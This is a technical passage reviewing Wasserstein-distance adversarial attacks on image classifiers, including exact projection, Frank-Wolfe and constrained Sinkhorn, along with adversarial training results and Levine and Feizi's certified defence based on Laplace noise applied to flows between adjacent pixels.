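The exact projection onto a ball of radius 0.5 lies at distance 0.5, but Projected Sinkhorn returned images at distances of 0.267, 0.402 and 0.437 as the entropy weight decreased. A ball of radius 1.0 already contained the image, so its distance should have stayed at 0.797, but the algorithm reduced it to between 0.356 and 0.555. Reducing the entropy weight raised the number of rounds from 28 to 205 for radius 0.5, and at the smallest weight the computation failed numerically.

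The cause is easiest to see on a uniformly gray image that needs no projection. The right plan leaves all the mass where it is, but the entropy term penalizes such a concentrated plan and favors one in which neighboring pixels exchange mass. These exchanges cancel out in the image but still count toward the transport cost, so the plan can use up the budget while hardly changing the image. Wu and colleagues note that the entropy term grows with the number of pixels, so larger images need a smaller weight on that term.

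The error matters most when gradient steps are small. Each step moves the image slightly outward and the projection then pulls it back toward the original, so the attack stays near the center of the ball. Large steps overcome the pull but make progress erratic. On 100 MNIST digits with a budget of 0.5, the images from projected Sinkhorn were on average only 0.110 from the originals. Those from an exact projection averaged 0.445, even after a correction that kept their pixels within the valid range.

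### Exact projection by bisection

Wu and colleagues optimize the transport plan directly, without treating the adversarial image as a separate unknown. The column sums of any plan give an image, so the attacker can leave them unconstrained and maximize the network's loss over plans whose rows sum to x and whose transport cost stays within the budget. The gradient is no harder to compute, since the effect of sending mass from pixel i to pixel j depends only on the loss gradient at pixel j.

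A gradient step produces a table G that generally breaks the constraints, and the projection must find the nearest permitted plan. Without the budget, this would be simple because each row could be projected separately onto a simplex, the set of nonnegative entries with the right sum. Projecting a row means subtracting one constant from every entry and replacing negative results with zero, with the constant chosen so that the row has the right sum.

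The budget couples the rows through a single constraint, so one multiplier ψ is enough to enforce it. For a given ψ, the algorithm subtracts ψ · C(i, j) from each entry of G, projects each row onto its simplex, and adds up the transport cost. Increasing ψ never increases this cost, so the algorithm can find the right value by bisection. At each step, it keeps the upper half of the interval of possible values if the plan is over budget and the lower half if it is under.

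Suppose a three-pixel row has all its mass on the first pixel, and the budget is 0.3. The distances from the first pixel are (0, 1, 2). After a gradient step, the first row of G is (0.8, 0.6, 0.4), and the other rows stay at zero because their pixels have no mass.

| Price ψ | Row after subtracting the price | After simplex projection | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (0.8, 0.6, 0.4) | (0.533, 0.333, 0.133) | 0.6 |
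| 0.8 | (0.8, −0.2, −1.2) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 0.4 | (0.8, 0.2, −0.4) | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | (0.8, 0.4, 0) | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.3 |

With a movement penalty of 0, the plan exceeds the budget, and with a penalty of 0.8, no mass moves. The midpoint, 0.4, leaves some of the budget unused. The next midpoint, 0.2, uses exactly the budget of 0.3, so the projected plan keeps 70% of the mass in place and moves 30% by one pixel.

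Wu and colleagues call this method dual projection. They also derived an upper bound on the Lagrange multiplier for the transport budget, from which bisection can start, and in their experiments bisection finished in about 15 rounds. An earlier attempt that alternated between the row constraints and the budget converged much more slowly. With local windows, a round of dual projection takes O(nk² log k) time, which in theory is slightly more than a round of projected Sinkhorn. In practice it ran five to seven times faster on MNIST and CIFAR-10, partly because it doesn't have to evaluate the Lambert function.

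### The Frank-Wolfe attack

Wu and colleagues built another attack that needs no projection, using an optimization method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. At each step, a routine called a linear minimization oracle finds the permitted plan that would be best if the loss were linear. The attack then moves part of the way from the current plan toward that one. Any weighted average of two permitted plans is also permitted, so the attack never leaves the ball.

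Bisection on a transport penalty almost works here too, but the right penalty may not determine the plan. Suppose one pixel holds all the mass, a neighboring pixel lies one step away, and the budget is 0.5. The linear problem minimizes an objective to which each unit of mass contributes 1 if it stays and −1 if it moves. The best permitted plan moves half the mass. The right penalty is 2, since a moved unit then contributes −1 + 2 = 1, the same as one that stays. But at this penalty every split is equally good, including moving all the mass, which uses twice the budget, so a tiny rounding error can make the method return that plan.

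Adding a small entropy term removes the tie, because the amount moved then changes smoothly with the multiplier and is exactly one half when the multiplier is 2. Wu and colleagues gave this term a weight of 1/1000 on all three datasets. Entropy does less harm here, where it makes the choice of direction slightly less exact, than in projected Sinkhorn, where it pulls the image back to the center after every step. A round of this oracle takes a third to half as long as a round of dual projection.

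### How far accuracy falls

Wu and colleagues ran all three attacks on ordinary networks, including the first Wasserstein attacks on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, of which the network classified 72% correctly without an attack. The projected Sinkhorn accuracies below are for the smallest entropy weight that caused no numerical failure at any radius tested.

| Attack | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.001 | CIFAR-10, 0.005 | ImageNet, 0.001 | ImageNet, 0.005 |
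| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projected Sinkhorn | 96.5% | 40.1% | 89.9% | 65.6% | 61.2% | 38.1% |
| Dual projection | 63.4% | 0.0% | 30.3% | 3.4% | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 67.5% | 0.1% | 33.5% | 3.7% | 10.0% | 7.0% |
| Dual projection, pixel range ignored | 42.6% | 0.0% | 25.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10, dual projection reduces accuracy to 3.4% at radius 0.005. At the same radius, projected Sinkhorn with its original entropy weight of 1/3000 leaves accuracy at 85.7%. Projected Sinkhorn had needed a radius twenty times as large for a result similar to dual projection's. The comparison favors projected Sinkhorn because its images did not have to stay within the valid pixel range.

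Enforcing the valid pixel range weakens the new attacks, but the effect is large only on MNIST at small radii. Wu and colleagues add a Lagrange multiplier for each pixel, which rises when the pixel would receive more brightness than it can show. They then alternate between adjusting these multipliers and bisecting on the multiplier for the transport constraint. This takes a few hundred alternations, too many to repeat at every gradient step, so they apply the correction once, at the end.

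A correction applied at the end of an attack can undo much of its effect. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, Frank-Wolfe without the correction left less than 1% accuracy at every radius. With the correction, accuracy rose from 4.8% at radius 0.1 to 39.6% at radius 0.5. A larger ball contains every adversarial image in a smaller one, so the true accuracy can't rise with the radius. The correction must have made many successful attacks fail.

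### Constrained Sinkhorn and a better gradient step

Hu and colleagues enforce the pixel range inside the projection itself. They keep projected Sinkhorn and require that no pixel of the normalized image exceed r, which is 1 divided by the original image's total brightness. If a digit is as bright as 100 white pixels, r is 0.01. Each pixel gets a further dual variable,

φ(j) = max(0, (w(j) − r)/γ − β(j)),

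which stays at zero unless the pixel would be brighter than white. The projected image becomes z(j) = w(j) − γ · (β(j) + φ(j)).

The extra constraint raised the time needed to attack the MNIST test set from 34 to 78 minutes. Hu and colleagues cut this to 38 minutes by starting each projection from the dual variables of the previous one, since consecutive images in an attack are similar. They also stop the algorithm only when the transport cost is within 1% of the budget and the total mass is almost exactly right.

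The attack by Hu and colleagues is strong because of the step it takes before the projection. Wong and colleagues used only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel changed by the same amount. Hu and colleagues change each pixel in proportion to its gradient, which is the standard step for an L2 attack, and scale the step so that the largest change is 6% of the image's total mass. If the total mass is 1 and three pixels have gradients of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.05, a sign step of this size changes them by 0.06, 0.06 and −0.06. The L2 step changes them by 0.06, about 0.007 and about −0.003, so most of the change is where it raises the loss most.

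Hu and colleagues multiply their radii by the number of pixels in the image, so their numbers look far larger than those in other papers. Their radius of 100 on MNIST is equivalent to 100/784, or about 0.13, elsewhere. The table below divides their radii by the number of pixels, counting a CIFAR-10 image as 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. It gives the accuracy of the networks that Wong and colleagues adversarially trained, and separates the effect of the larger step from that of the L2 direction.

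| Attack | MNIST, 0.13 | MNIST, 0.26 | MNIST, 0.64 | CIFAR-10, 0.10 | CIFAR-10, 0.20 | CIFAR-10, 0.49 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original attack | 94% | 91% | 83% | 82% | 81% | 80% |
| With larger step | 88% | 69% | 12% | 55% | 23% | 1% |
| With larger step and L2 direction | 39% | 8% | 1% | 20% | 9% | 1% |

The larger step alone gives nearly the full gain at large radii, but at small radii most of the gain on MNIST comes from the L2 direction. Increasing the step further makes little difference, and steps above 8% of the mass cause numerical errors.

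Both 2020 papers test their attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST network from Wong and colleagues, so the attacks can be roughly compared, although neither paper tests the other's. Dual projection reduces the network's accuracy to 1.1% at radius 0.1, while constrained Sinkhorn with the L2 step reduces it only to 39% at the larger radius of 0.13. The entropy term probably still limits Hu and colleagues' constrained Sinkhorn attack, even with a much better gradient step.

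### Networks retrained against the stronger attacks

Wu and colleagues used Frank-Wolfe, their fastest attack, to train new networks. The next table compares these networks with ordinary ones and with ones trained against projected Sinkhorn, at radius 0.5 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks, with the pixel-range correction applied to the two new attacks.

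| Network | No attack | Projected Sinkhorn | Strongest attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.9% | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, trained against projected Sinkhorn | 97.3% | 86.5% | 0.6% |
| MNIST, trained against Frank-Wolfe | 95.8% | 90.5% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.8% | 65.6% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against projected Sinkhorn | 81.7% | 81.0% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Frank-Wolfe | 82.6% | 80.1% | 56.8% |

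On MNIST, adversarial training against projected Sinkhorn gave almost no real protection, and at small radii it made the network less robust. At radius 0.1, the dual projection attack leaves the ordinary network with 63.4% accuracy and the adversarially trained one with 1.1%. Wu and colleagues think the trained network had overfitted to one attack. The same training did help on CIFAR-10, but the 76% accuracy that Wong and colleagues measured at radius 0.1 was far too high, since stronger attacks reduce accuracy to about 41% at radius 0.005.

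Wu and colleagues trained their MNIST network at radius 0.3, and training collapsed when they tried 0.4 or 0.5. The network's accuracy under attack falls from 59.7% to 44.6% if the attacker may use pixel values outside the valid range.

Hu and colleagues trained networks against their own attack, gradually increasing the radius. At a radius of about 0.13, their MNIST network has 81% accuracy under that attack, compared with 39% for the earlier network. On CIFAR-10, at a radius of about 0.10, the accuracies are 52% and 20%. At large radii, though, their networks do worse than the earlier ones against the original, weaker attack, and using a larger network did not eliminate the difference.

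One of their measurements suggests that the attack still misses some adversarial images. As the radius grows from about 0.2 to 1.6, the accuracy of their retrained CIFAR-10 network stays at 43%, while the MNIST network's accuracy falls from 67% to 1% over a similar range. The eightfold increase in radius probably adds adversarial images on CIFAR-10 that the attack fails to find.

### Why some perturbations follow the shapes in an image

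Wu and colleagues attribute the shape-following perturbations of Wong and colleagues to the entropy term and explain how that term alone could produce them. A large entropy term makes every pixel spread part of its mass evenly over its neighbors. If each pixel in the row (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) sends 10% of its brightness to each neighbor, the pixels inside the white area receive as much as they send, and the black pixels farther away receive nothing. The result is (1, 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), which differs from the original only where white meets black. This change is a slight blur that uses no information from the network's gradient.

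The best evidence is that the outlines appear when the entropy weight in the Frank-Wolfe attack rises from 1/1000 to 10. Wong and colleagues found that too much entropy blurred the images and made the attack fail.

This shows that Wu and colleagues are right about the outlines, but the Wasserstein distance still has some effect on where perturbations appear. An L-infinity attack can brighten any black pixel in the background of a digit. With 5-by-5 windows, a Wasserstein attack can brighten a background pixel only if a nonblack pixel lies within two rows and two columns of it, so the perturbation stays near the digit whatever the entropy weight.

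### Attacks since 2020

Projected Sinkhorn, the 2019 attack, remained in use after stronger attacks had appeared. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) tests methods for recovering a clean image from an attacked one, and includes projected Sinkhorn at radius 0.1 as an attack not used in training. It was harder to undo than the Lp attacks, though dual projection might have been harder still. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applies a Wasserstein version of projected gradient descent to time series. This attack takes longer than an L-infinity attack of the same perturbation scale, but in most cases it succeeds more often.

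The n² entries of a full transport plan still limited researchers who did not use local windows. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) alters the internal features of an image generator and uses the entropy-based approximation to measure how much the picture has changed. The approximation was feasible on MNIST but not on ImageNet, where the experiments use the L2 distance instead.

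Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense*, object to measuring Wasserstein distance over pixels, because swapping the left and right halves of a picture moves pixel mass far even though the picture still contains the same things. They cut each image into small patches and compare the two collections of patches without regard to position, so the swap has a distance of zero. Their attack trains a generator network to produce images that have similar patches but are classified differently. It can turn a photograph of one volcano into a picture of several volcanoes with different shapes and sizes. The attack keeps the distance low during training but sets no fixed limit on it, so its success rates are a poor measure of robustness within a Wasserstein ball.

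Several recent papers use "Wasserstein attack" to mean a shift of a whole data distribution. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025), the attacker has one budget for an entire test set and can change some images more than others. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) shifts datasets in a similar way to see which features influence a model's predictions. The radii in these papers are not comparable with those for attacks on single images.

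For single images, Wegel and colleagues avoided the transport plan by solving instead for the amounts of mass that pass between horizontally or vertically adjacent pixels. Levine and Feizi had introduced this way of describing an image change for their defense. An MNIST digit has only 1,512 such pairs, and the projection becomes a small convex problem that standard software can solve. In first experiments, with both attacks limited to 30 steps, the attack by Wegel and colleagues was about 160 times faster than that of Wong and colleagues and produced perturbations about 1.2 times as large.

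## Representing a change to an image as flow between adjacent pixels

Verifiers that track an interval for each pixel fail against Wasserstein attacks because, as Wong and colleagues pointed out, an attacker can empty or fill any single pixel even within a small Wasserstein ball. Levine and Feizi avoid this problem by describing a perturbation as the amounts of mass moved between adjacent pixels. This turns the Wasserstein distance into an L1 norm, for which Laplace noise already gave guarantees.

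### Why tracking an interval for each pixel fails

Most neural networks contain units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. To prove anything about such a network, a verifier usually needs the lowest and highest input each unit can receive. Verifiers use intervals because intervals give these limits with the least computation.

On MNIST the starting intervals are already useless. The average pixel in the training set has a brightness of 0.1307 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to WestGrid's course page *Zoom The MNIST*. A typical digit therefore has the total brightness of about 102.5 white pixels, and moving all the brightness of one white pixel to an adjacent pixel changes the image by a Wasserstein distance of 1/102.5, or 0.0098. The MNIST attacks of 2019 started at a radius of 0.3, about thirty times that distance.

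With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can move one white pixel's worth of brightness 51 pixels, which is farther than the 38-pixel straight line between opposite corners of the image. Any of the 784 pixels can therefore become fully black or fully white, so every pixel's interval runs from 0 to 1, and the intervals allow every possible image, including all the other digits.

Smaller radii don't help much, because the intervals don't reflect that all the pixels share one budget. Suppose a unit adds up the brightness of ten white pixels along the edge of a stroke, and the radius is 0.01. The attacker can remove about one pixel's worth of brightness in total, so the sum stays above 8.9. But the attacker could empty any one of the ten pixels, so each pixel's interval runs from 0 to 1, and the verifier's lower bound on the sum is 0.

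The other parts of a certification method can handle the Wasserstein ball without difficulty. In one existing method, the only new step is maximizing a linear function over the ball, and Wong and colleagues derived a simplified version of projected Sinkhorn to do this. But the method still requires intervals for the units inside the network.

Wong and colleagues expected the same difficulty for attacks with a limited L1 norm, which can also concentrate the whole allowed change on a few pixels. Randomized smoothing with Laplace noise had already overcome the difficulty for L1 attacks, since its proof needs no intervals. Defenders could reuse that proof if they could rewrite the Wasserstein distance as an L1 norm.

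### Moving mass only between neighbors

The rewriting comes from computer vision. In *An Efficient Earth Mover's Distance Algorithm for Robust Histogram Comparison* (2007), Ling and Okada wanted to compare local image features by Wasserstein distance. Two images with 300 features each require 90,000 comparisons, and the existing algorithm's running time grew faster than the cube of the number of histogram cells. A histogram on a grid has the same structure as a normalized image, so their result applies directly to pixels.

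The ground distance is L1. Suppose a transport plan moves some mass two columns to the right and one row down, at a cost of 3 per unit. Three moves between adjacent pixels, each at a cost of 1 per unit, give the same result for the same total cost. Any longer move can be split in the same way, first along the row and then along the column. Mass that stays in place costs nothing and can be left out. A plan therefore only has to list how much mass moves from each pixel to its neighbors above, below, left and right.

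For an image with n rows and m columns, representing a change as flow between adjacent pixels reduces the number of unknowns from n²m² to about 4nm. On MNIST the number falls from 614,656 to 3,024, slightly below 4 × 784 because pixels at the border have fewer neighbors. The number of equations also halves. A transport plan needs one equation for the total of each row and column in its table, while the flow version needs only one per pixel, setting the mass sent minus the mass received equal to the pixel's loss of brightness. In Ling and Okada's timing tests, the running time grew only with the square of the number of cells.

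Levine and Feizi halve the number of unknowns again by keeping one signed number, the net flow, for each pair of adjacent pixels. If 0.3 moves from one pixel to its right neighbor and 0.1 moves back, moving 0.2 to the right has the same effect and reduces the total amount moved from 0.4 to 0.2. Keeping only the net flows leaves about 2nm unknowns, or exactly 1,512 for an MNIST digit.

This representation doesn't work with the straight-line L2 ground distance, under which a diagonal move has length 1.41 but a route through a shared neighbor has length 2. Adding diagonal links isn't enough, because a move of two columns and one row has length 2.24, while a diagonal step followed by a horizontal one has length 2.41. *On the Computation of Kantorovich-Wasserstein Distances between 2D-Histograms* (2018) shows that four neighbors per pixel give the exact distance for L1, and eight do so for L-infinity,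 the larger of the horizontal and vertical offsets. For L2, the paper's guarantee of exactness requires links that can reach across the whole image. Levine and Feizi's proof requires L1 because it depends on the four-neighbor grid.

### Local flow plans

Levine and Feizi call the list of signed amounts a local flow plan, written δ. It has two parts. The number h(i, j) is the mass that passes from the pixel in row i and column j to its right neighbor, and v(i, j) is the mass that passes to the neighbor below. A negative number means that mass moves left or up. Applying the plan to an image x gives a new image Δ(x, δ) with pixel values

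Δ(x, δ)(i, j) = x(i, j) + v(i − 1, j) − v(i, j) + h(i, j − 1) − h(i, j),

where any flow across the border of the image is zero. Each pixel gains what arrives from above and from the left and loses what it passes down and to the right.

The formula subtracts each flow from one pixel and adds it to the next, so the total mass stays at 1. The plan has no order in time and can carry a mass of 0.2 through a completely black pixel, since only the net flow at each pixel matters.

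A plan can remove more mass from a pixel than the pixel contains. If a pixel with mass 0.05 sends 0.2 to the right and receives nothing, its new value is −0.15. Levine and Feizi allow this, so Δ(x, δ) is not always a valid image. Allowing it makes any list of numbers a permitted plan, and the plans form a vector space called the flow domain. A plan for a color image has separate flows for each channel. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,984 pairs of adjacent pixels per channel and therefore 5,952 flows.

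Plans are additive:

Δ(Δ(x, δ), δ′) = Δ(x, δ + δ′).

Applying one plan and then another is the same as applying their sum, because each flow changes pixel values by an amount that does not depend on the image. Wegel and colleagues write the result of applying plan δ to image x as x + Aδ. Each column of the matrix A has one −1, for the pixel that loses mass, and one +1, for the pixel that gains it.

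### The smallest flow plan and the Wasserstein distance

The L1 norm of a flow plan, ‖δ‖₁, is the sum of its flows without their signs. Since each flow covers one step, this is the total mass times distance that the plan moves. Levine and Feizi's central lemma states that, with L1 ground distance,

W1(x, x′) = minimum of ‖δ‖₁ over all δ for which Δ(x, δ) = x′.

The proof turns transport plans into flow plans and back, showing that neither change raises the cost.

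An optimal transport plan from x to x′ can be converted into a flow plan that turns x into x′ and has an L1 norm of at most W1. Each amount of mass in the transport plan is assigned a route along the row and then along the column. That amount is added to every flow on the route, or subtracted where the route runs left or up. An amount M that travels d steps therefore adds at most M · d to the norm. If two routes cross the same pair of pixels in opposite directions, their flows partly cancel, which lowers the norm. Some transport plan always exists, so some flow plan does too.

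For the other direction, we take any flow plan that turns x into x′ and treat each flow as a shipment between two neighbors. Suppose a pixel both receives and sends a shipment. If 0.3 arrives from pixel a and 0.2 leaves for pixel c, we replace 0.2 of each with a direct shipment of 0.2 from a to c. The direct route is never longer than the route through the middle pixel, so the transport cost cannot rise. If a and c are the same pixel, no replacement shipment is needed.

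Ling and Okada repeat this step until no pixel both receives and sends. The procedure ends because each replacement removes at least one shipment at the chosen pixel, and pixels that already only send or only receive stay that way. The remaining shipments move exactly the brightness that each pixel loses or gains. Together with the mass that stays in place, they form a valid transport plan, even if the original flow plan took more from some pixel than it held. The transport cost of this plan is at most ‖δ‖₁, so no flow plan has a norm below W1.

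A different argument makes it easy to check that a particular flow plan is the smallest. Give every pixel a height f(i), chosen so that the heights of adjacent pixels differ by at most 1. Moving one unit of mass by one step then changes the sum of mass times height by at most 1. Every flow plan from x to x′ therefore satisfies

Σ f(i) · (x(i) − x′(i)) ≤ ‖δ‖₁.

If some set of heights makes the left side equal to the norm of a given plan, no smaller plan exists. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) shows that the best heights always make the left side equal to W1. It traces the flow version of the problem to 1952 work by Beckmann that researchers have also used to model traffic congestion. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) states this equality for any network of points, with the ground distance measured along the links.

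### The one-dimensional case

In a single row of pixels, finding the flow plan takes only addition and subtraction. Mass can get from the first i pixels to the rest of the row only by crossing the boundary after pixel i. The flow across that boundary must therefore equal the mass that the first i pixels lose:

δ(i) = (x(1) + … + x(i)) − (x′(1) + … + x′(i)).

Suppose x is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and x′ is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The first pixel holds 0.5 before the change and 0.3 after, so 0.2 crosses the first boundary. The first two pixels together hold 0.8 before and 0.6 after, so 0.2 also crosses the second boundary. The flow plan is (0.2, 0.2), and W1 is 0.4. We can confirm this by assigning the pixels heights of 2, 1 and 0, since the sum of mass times height falls by 0.4, from 1.3 to 0.9.

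The flow plan (0.2, 0.2) is the only one that turns x into x′, because the formula determines the flow across each boundary. But more than one transport plan has the minimum cost. One sends 0.2 directly from the first pixel to the third, and another sends 0.2 from the first to the second and 0.2 from the second to the third. Both have a cost of 0.4, and both convert to the same flow plan.

Because the flow plan is unique, flows can serve as coordinates for images. We can fix a reference image, say r = (1, 0, 0), and describe every other image by the flow plan that produces it from r. The image x then has coordinates (0.5, 0.2), because half the mass leaves the first pixel and 0.2 continues to the third. The image x′ has coordinates (0.7, 0.4). The L1 distance between the two sets of coordinates is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which equals the W1 distance between x and x′. The two distances are equal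 for every pair of one-dimensional images, so a Wasserstein attack on a row of pixels is exactly an L1 attack on its flow coordinates.

### Loops in two dimensions

In a two-dimensional image, mass can take different routes between the same two pixels. Take a 2 × 2 image with 0.4 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.2 and 0.1 in the bottom row. An attacker moves 0.1 from the top left pixel to the bottom right one, which leaves 0.3 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.2 and 0.2 in the bottom row. The image has four pairs of adjacent pixels, one along each side of the square. In the table, a positive number means a flow to the right or down.

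| Flow plan | Top side | Right side | Bottom side | Left side | L1 norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across, then down | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Down, then across | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Half by each route | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Across, then down, plus 0.3 clockwise round the square | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.4 |

All four plans produce the same image. The last one also sends 0.3 round the whole square, so every pixel receives an extra 0.3 and passes it on. Such a loop changes no pixel but adds to the norm. The attacker could send any amount round the square, so infinitely many flow plans produce this image. Infinitely many of them also have the minimum norm of 0.2, because any split of the flow between the two direct routes gives that norm.

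Larger images have much more of this freedom. A 28 × 28 image has 28 × 27 = 756 horizontal flows and as many vertical ones, 1,512 in total. The image itself can change in only 783 independent directions, because its 784 pixel values must still sum to 1. The difference, 729, is the number of independent loops, one around the four pixels of each of the image's 27 × 27 blocks of size 2 × 2. Any larger loop is a sum of these small ones, because loops in the same direction around neighboring blocks have opposite flows between the two pixels they share, and these cancel. A single row of 28 pixels has no loops, because it has 27 flows and 27 independent directions of change.

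The flow plans that turn a given reference image into a particular MNIST digit therefore form a 729-dimensional set. Ling and Okada's algorithm searches only the plans whose nonzero flows contain no closed circuit, which always include an optimal one. Such a plan uses at most 783 of the 1,512 flows on an MNIST digit.

### Why one representation within the radius is enough

Because of the loops, flow plans no longer give each two-dimensional image a unique set of coordinates. For the reference image, Levine and Feizi's proof uses a uniformly gray image u. Let δx be any flow plan that produces x from u, and δx′ any plan that produces x′. By additivity, the difference δx′ − δx is a flow plan from x to x′. Its norm is therefore at least as large as the smallest such plan:

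W1(x, x′) ≤ ‖δx′ − δx‖₁.

The two sides can differ widely. In the 2 × 2 example, if δx′ differs from δx by the last plan in the table, the L1 distance is 1.4, while W1 is 0.2. Even two representations of the same image can be any distance apart.

This inequality seems to bound the flow distance in the wrong direction for a certificate. The attacker chooses an image close to x in Wasserstein distance, and the defender needs it to be close in the flow domain too. But a lower bound of W1 on the flow distance doesn't rule out a very large one.

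But the defender can choose the representation of x′. Adding the smallest flow plan from x to x′ to δx gives a representation of x′ whose L1 distance from δx is exactly W1, the Wasserstein distance between the two images. Every image within Wasserstein distance ρ of x therefore has a representation within L1 distance ρ of δx.

One close representation is enough, because the classifier receives only the image that a flow plan produces and so gives the same class for every representation of that image. Suppose a proof shows that the class stays the same for all flow plans within L1 distance 0.25 of δx. In the 2 × 2 example, one representation of x′ is outside this region, at distance 1.4, but another is inside it, at distance 0.2. The classifier must therefore give x′ the same class as x. The defender doesn't have to find the closer representation, because the lemma guarantees that it exists.

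The inequality shows that no flow plan within L1 distance ρ of δx produces an image farther than ρ from x, so a guarantee in the flow domain doesn't have to cover any real images outside the Wasserstein ball. The guarantee must still cover plans that produce negative pixel values, which an attacker could never submit as an image. Wegel and colleagues note that a random flow plan for a 28 × 28 image almost never produces a valid image, and their later verification framework can exclude the invalid plans. Covering these plans may reduce the certifiable radius, but the guarantee remains correct.

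Levine and Feizi don't even have to compute δx for the image they want to protect. For any additional flow plan η,

Δ(u, δx + η) = Δ(x, η).

Neither the reference image nor the choice of representation affects the result, so the defense can apply Laplace noise directly to the flows of the original image.

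## The certificate from Laplace noise on flows

Levine and Feizi classify an image by applying many random local flow plans to it, labeling each resulting image with the base classifier, and taking a vote over the labels. Each plan contains one independent Laplace draw for every pair of adjacent pixels.

### The theorem and its proof

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of the normalized image x gets the winning class, and let q be the same probability for the runner-up. Levine and Feizi's theorem states that if

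p ≥ exp(2√2 · ρ/σ) · q,

then the same class also wins, or at worst ties, on every normalized image within Wasserstein distance ρ of x. Here σ is the noise level on each flow, and the ground distance is L1.

The proof turns this claim about images into one about lists of flows, where the L1 bound already applies.

1. Fix a reference image. The proof uses the uniformly gray image u. At least one local flow plan δx turns it into x, so x = Δ(u, δx).
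2. View the classifier as a function of flows. If f is the base classifier, let g(δ) = f(Δ(u, δ)). Any list of numbers is a permitted plan, so g is defined on the whole flow domain.
3. Use additivity. If η is the random plan, the noisy copy of x is Δ(x, η) = Δ(u, δx + η). Running f on noisy copies of x therefore gives the same votes as running g on δx with Laplace noise added to every flow.
4. Apply the L1 bound. The attacker's image x̃ has a representation within L1 distance ρ of δx. Between these two points, the probability of each class changes by a factor of at most exp(ρ/b), where b is the Laplace scale.

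On the attacked image, the winning class therefore keeps a probability of at least p · exp(−ρ/b), and no other class has more than q · exp(ρ/b). The winning class stays ahead as long as p · exp(−ρ/b) ≥ q · exp(ρ/b), or equivalently p ≥ exp(2ρ/b) · q. Substituting b = σ/√2 gives the theorem.

Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. At a distance ρ where exp(ρ/b) is 2, the winning class has probability at least 0.45 and the runner-up has at most 0.2. When exp(ρ/b) reaches 3, both bounds are 0.3 and the guarantee no longer holds.

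The proof uses no facts about the network. Lecuyer and colleagues rely on the standard property of differential privacy that any computation on a private output keeps the privacy guarantee. Turning noisy flows into an image and running a neural network on that image are both such computations.

By the identity in step 3, neither the choice of δx nor the reference image affects the votes, so the proof can also work directly from x. If δ* is the smallest flow plan from x to x̃, then

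Δ(x̃, η) = Δ(x, δ* + η).

A noisy copy of the attacked image is therefore a noisy copy of the original with the noise centered on δ* instead of zero. The Laplace inequality compares these two noise distributions.

### The meaning of σ and the two factors of √2

Levine and Feizi write their noise as Laplace(0, σ), where σ is the standard deviation, although the second parameter in this notation is usually the scale b. The labels on their tables and the statement of their result for color images confirm this. The exponent in the theorem also fits only this reading, because it would be 2ρ/σ if σ were the scale.

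The √2 comes from Lecuyer and colleagues, who set the standard deviation of the input noise to √2 · L/ε, where L is the size of the attack and exp(ε) is the largest factor by which a probability can change. One formula later in their paper omits the √2, so using it with a standard deviation would overstate the radius by 41%. If a programmer instead passes σ to a library function that expects the scale, the noise is 1.41 times as strong as intended, and the computed radius is still valid but smaller than it could be.

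Converting to the L2 ground distance that Wong and colleagues use introduces another factor of √2. An attack of size ρ in their units can measure up to √2 · ρ in the theorem's units. Putting √2 · ρ into the exponent gives 2√2 · √2 · ρ/σ = 4ρ/σ.

Like Cohen and colleagues, Levine and Feizi also replace q with 1 − p. The working condition is

p ≥ exp(4ρ/σ) · (1 − p),

and solving for the largest ρ gives the certified radius for L2 ground distance:

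ρ = (σ/4) · ln(p/(1 − p)).

For L1 ground distance, the constant is 2√2 instead of 4. The baseline adds Laplace noise to the pixels instead. Because the L1 distance is at most twice W1, the baseline's exponent is 4√2 · ρ/σ. At equal p and σ, the baseline's radius is smaller by a factor of √2.

### What the noise looks like in pixels

In a row of three pixels, noisy flows of 0.010 and −0.004 change the pixels by −0.010, +0.014 and −0.004, which sum to zero.

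An interior pixel of a two-dimensional image takes part in four flows. Its noise is

v(i − 1, j) − v(i, j) + h(i, j − 1) − h(i, j),

where each term is an independent Laplace draw with variance σ². The variances add up to 4σ², so the standard deviation is 2σ. Pixels along the border have a variance of 3σ², and corner pixels 2σ². Two adjacent pixels share one flow with opposite signs, which gives them a covariance of −σ² and, away from the border, a correlation of −1/4. Pixels that aren't adjacent have uncorrelated noise.

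At σ = 0.01, the noise on an interior pixel has a standard deviation of 0.02. In a typical MNIST digit, a fully white pixel holds about 0.0098 of the total mass, so the standard deviation is about twice the difference between black and white. Levine and Feizi's base classifier still labels about 95% of these noisy copies correctly.

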